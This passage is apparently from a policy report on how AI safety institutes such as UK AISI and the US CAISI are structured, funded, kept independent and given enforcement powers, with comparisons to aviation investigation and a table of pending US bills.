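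With one body, the people who understand a finding can act on it, and no second agency has to start again. LabourList makes a similar case for turning UK AISI into a regulator, because it already has the expertise. (The article wants the regulator to enforce a ban on superintelligence, which goes much further than the EU's law.)

Developers may hide problems from a tester who can fine them. Suppose reporting a flaw would cause a delay that costs the developer €50 million. If officials discover one hidden flaw in ten, hiding it is cheaper on average unless being caught costs more than €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the highest EU fine is €600 million, which is just enough. If officials discovered only one in 20, the fine would have to exceed €1 billion. An institute that also regulates therefore needs good inspectors as well as large fines, or a rule that treats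 faults leniently if the developer reports them quickly.

A combined body may also be slow to admit its own mistakes. If the Office examines a model and finds no reason to act, and the model then causes a disaster, the Office would have to investigate its own judgement. It has had enforcement powers for only four months, so it is too early to tell how serious either problem is.

### The comparison with aviation

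Aviation separates regulation from accident investigation. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft and can ground them, while the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and makes recommendations. Congress made the Board fully independent in 1974, partly because investigators sometimes have to report that the regulator was at fault. Under international rules, an investigation is meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, and American law keeps the Board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. Pilots and manufacturers therefore have less to lose by telling investigators what happened.

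This supports keeping an AI safety institute separate from a regulator, but not making it purely advisory. The Board can demand records and compel witnesses to testify, though it can't ground an aircraft. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI has this combination of strong access and no power to enforce.

The comparison with aviation fails in other ways. Accident investigators study crashes that have already happened, and their recommendations make later flights safer. An AI safety institute mostly has to judge dangers that haven't yet caused harm, and a good recommendation may come too late if a model has already been irreversibly released. The aviation regulator also has long-established standards and its own engineers. An AI regulator would start with neither and would have to rely on the institute's specialists, so it would be much less separate from the institute than the aviation regulator is from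 accident investigators.

A bill in Congress would copy the investigators more directly. The ROOT CAUSE Act would create a board to find the causes of major cyber incidents, including AI-linked attacks, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. The board could not regulate, and nobody would face civil or criminal liability because of its findings. But it would sit inside the American cyber defence agency, CISA, whose own work it might have to criticise. It would also need a majority vote to open an investigation.

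### CAISI's place in Washington

The American government has shown that it can stop a model without a frontier AI law and without paying much attention to its own institute. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which forced the company to withdraw public access. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Members of both parties questioned the legal basis for the controls, and a legal technology company sued. According to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*, the restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, until the commerce secretary said Anthropic had addressed the government's concerns.

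CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, seems to have tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline. Its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle among advisers and business leaders with access to the president, in which CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence. If that is right, Anthropic's customers lost a product for weeks after a process that outsiders could not check.

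A government that feels threatened may intervene heavy-handedly under whatever law is available, even if its institute is purely advisory. This weakens one argument for keeping institutes advisory, that it prevents such intervention. A dedicated statute could at least require a technical finding, a deadline and a right of appeal.

Other decisions also bypassed CAISI. President Trump's June order assigned the design of classified tests to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, in consultation with other agencies. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software flaws, and NDTV noted that CAISI wasn't among the participants.

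CAISI's leadership has been unstable. Collin Burns, the director whom the White House removed in April, was a former Anthropic researcher. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials acted after they realised he had worked there. Fall left in July, but his departure may be less worrying, because a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In May the Commerce Department also removed, without explanation, a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The halt to publishing assessments followed in June.

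### The bills in Congress

Congress has several proposals for deciding who examines models and who can stop them.

| Bill | Who would examine models | Who could stop one | Latest known step | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, much as now | No new power | A House committee advanced it in June | Transformer |
| Great American AI Act | Private auditors, licensed by CAISI | No one on the auditors' advice alone, which developers could reject | Draft published in June | Transformer; Lau and colleagues |
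| FRONTIER Act | Independent auditors | The commerce secretary, if a model poses "an imminent catastrophic risk" | One of its authors is rewriting it | Crowell & Moring; Lau and colleagues |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The NSA in effect, since developers would generally have to follow its advice before release | Introduced on 10 November | MeriTalk |

The Great American AI Act would authorise up to $100 million for CAISI, which is more than the British institute's yearly budget and five times the first bill's ceiling of $20 million. Both bills would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law. The act would move CAISI out of NIST into another part of the Commerce Department. Some members of Congress have also discussed moving it to the Energy, State or War Department, because the Commerce Department's main purpose, promoting economic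 growth, can conflict with safety.

The American AI Security Act gives the main testing job to the NSA, which has more secret knowledge about cyber attacks but publishes much less. The Act allows 30 days for a review, plus a possible 30-day extension, and lets the developer release the model if the government misses the deadline. This protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed reviewer would in effect approve any model it failed to review in time. UK AISI's Zero Energy results, for example, came out well after such a deadline would have passed.

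In the November 2026 elections the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, may take the FRONTIER Act forward without her Republican co-author. Her new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement.

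The Democrats can now set the agenda but can't pass a contested law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which is 31 more votes than the Democrats have in a full House and 11 more than they have in the Senate. A modest law that gives CAISI a permanent basis therefore seems more likely than one that creates a powerful regulator, unless another serious incident changes Republican minds.

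### Independence from companies and ministers

An institute's findings are useful only if people believe it would report bad news about both a developer and the government's own policy, and legal powers don't guarantee that they will believe this.

People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. A tester who hopes to return to industry may soften a report. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) raises a related problem at the research agency ARIA, whose chair, Matt Clifford, also had a role at Anthropic.

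Refusing to hire anyone from industry would be a bad remedy because it would exclude many of the best testers. An institute would lose fewer testers by making staff sell their shares and keeping them away from their former employer's models. If 15 of its 100 testers had recently worked for one developer, the other 85 could still test that developer's models. Such a rule should treat all companies alike. Burns's removal does not appear to meet that standard, because Transformer attributes it partly to the administration's hostility to one company.

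The House of Lords' *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) asked for stronger governance and transparency at the institute to prevent regulatory capture. It suggested measures including outside criticism of policy, public consultation on proposed technical standards, and a public statement, within six months of a senior appointment, confirming that any conflicts of interest had been dealt with.

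Handing the work to industry would make capture more likely. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called for an independent, industry-led body like the one that oversees parts of American finance. It could probably pay well and hire quickly, but it would depend on the firms whose models it judged. Some places are already introducing private audits. Illinois has passed the first state requirement for annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

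Secrecy can mislead the public even if every published report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests ten models and finds serious flaws in four. If it withholds the reports on three of the flawed models and publishes the other seven, readers will see a serious flaw in one model out of seven, or 14%, when the true figure is 40%. Requiring the institute to publish at least a short result for every model would prevent this. It could send details that might help an attacker to a parliamentary committee allowed to read classified material, like the one that oversees Britain's intelligence agencies.

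Ordinary parliamentary scrutiny has been rather weak so far. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to UK AISI's director that the institute had gone almost two months without confirming a requested meeting. Whistleblowers are another check, because they can reveal what neither the company nor the institute has published. According to SCL, former employees told the committee that contracts and financial penalties discourage staff from speaking, and the committee wants protected channels for whistleblowers.

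A legal right of access would remove developers' strongest leverage over an institute, the threat to withhold the next model. It would not reduce the influence of ministers, who appoint the director and set the budget. UK AISI is unusually close to them because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. That probably gets its warnings heard quickly, but it also makes it harder for the institute to contradict the prime minister in public.

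Transformer expects a legal basis to protect CAISI from a hostile administration. A law would make the institute harder to abolish, but one that only named CAISI and its tasks would not have kept Burns in the job or the assessments public. To do that, the law would also have to give the director a fixed term, limit the reasons for dismissal and let the institute publish without a minister's approval.
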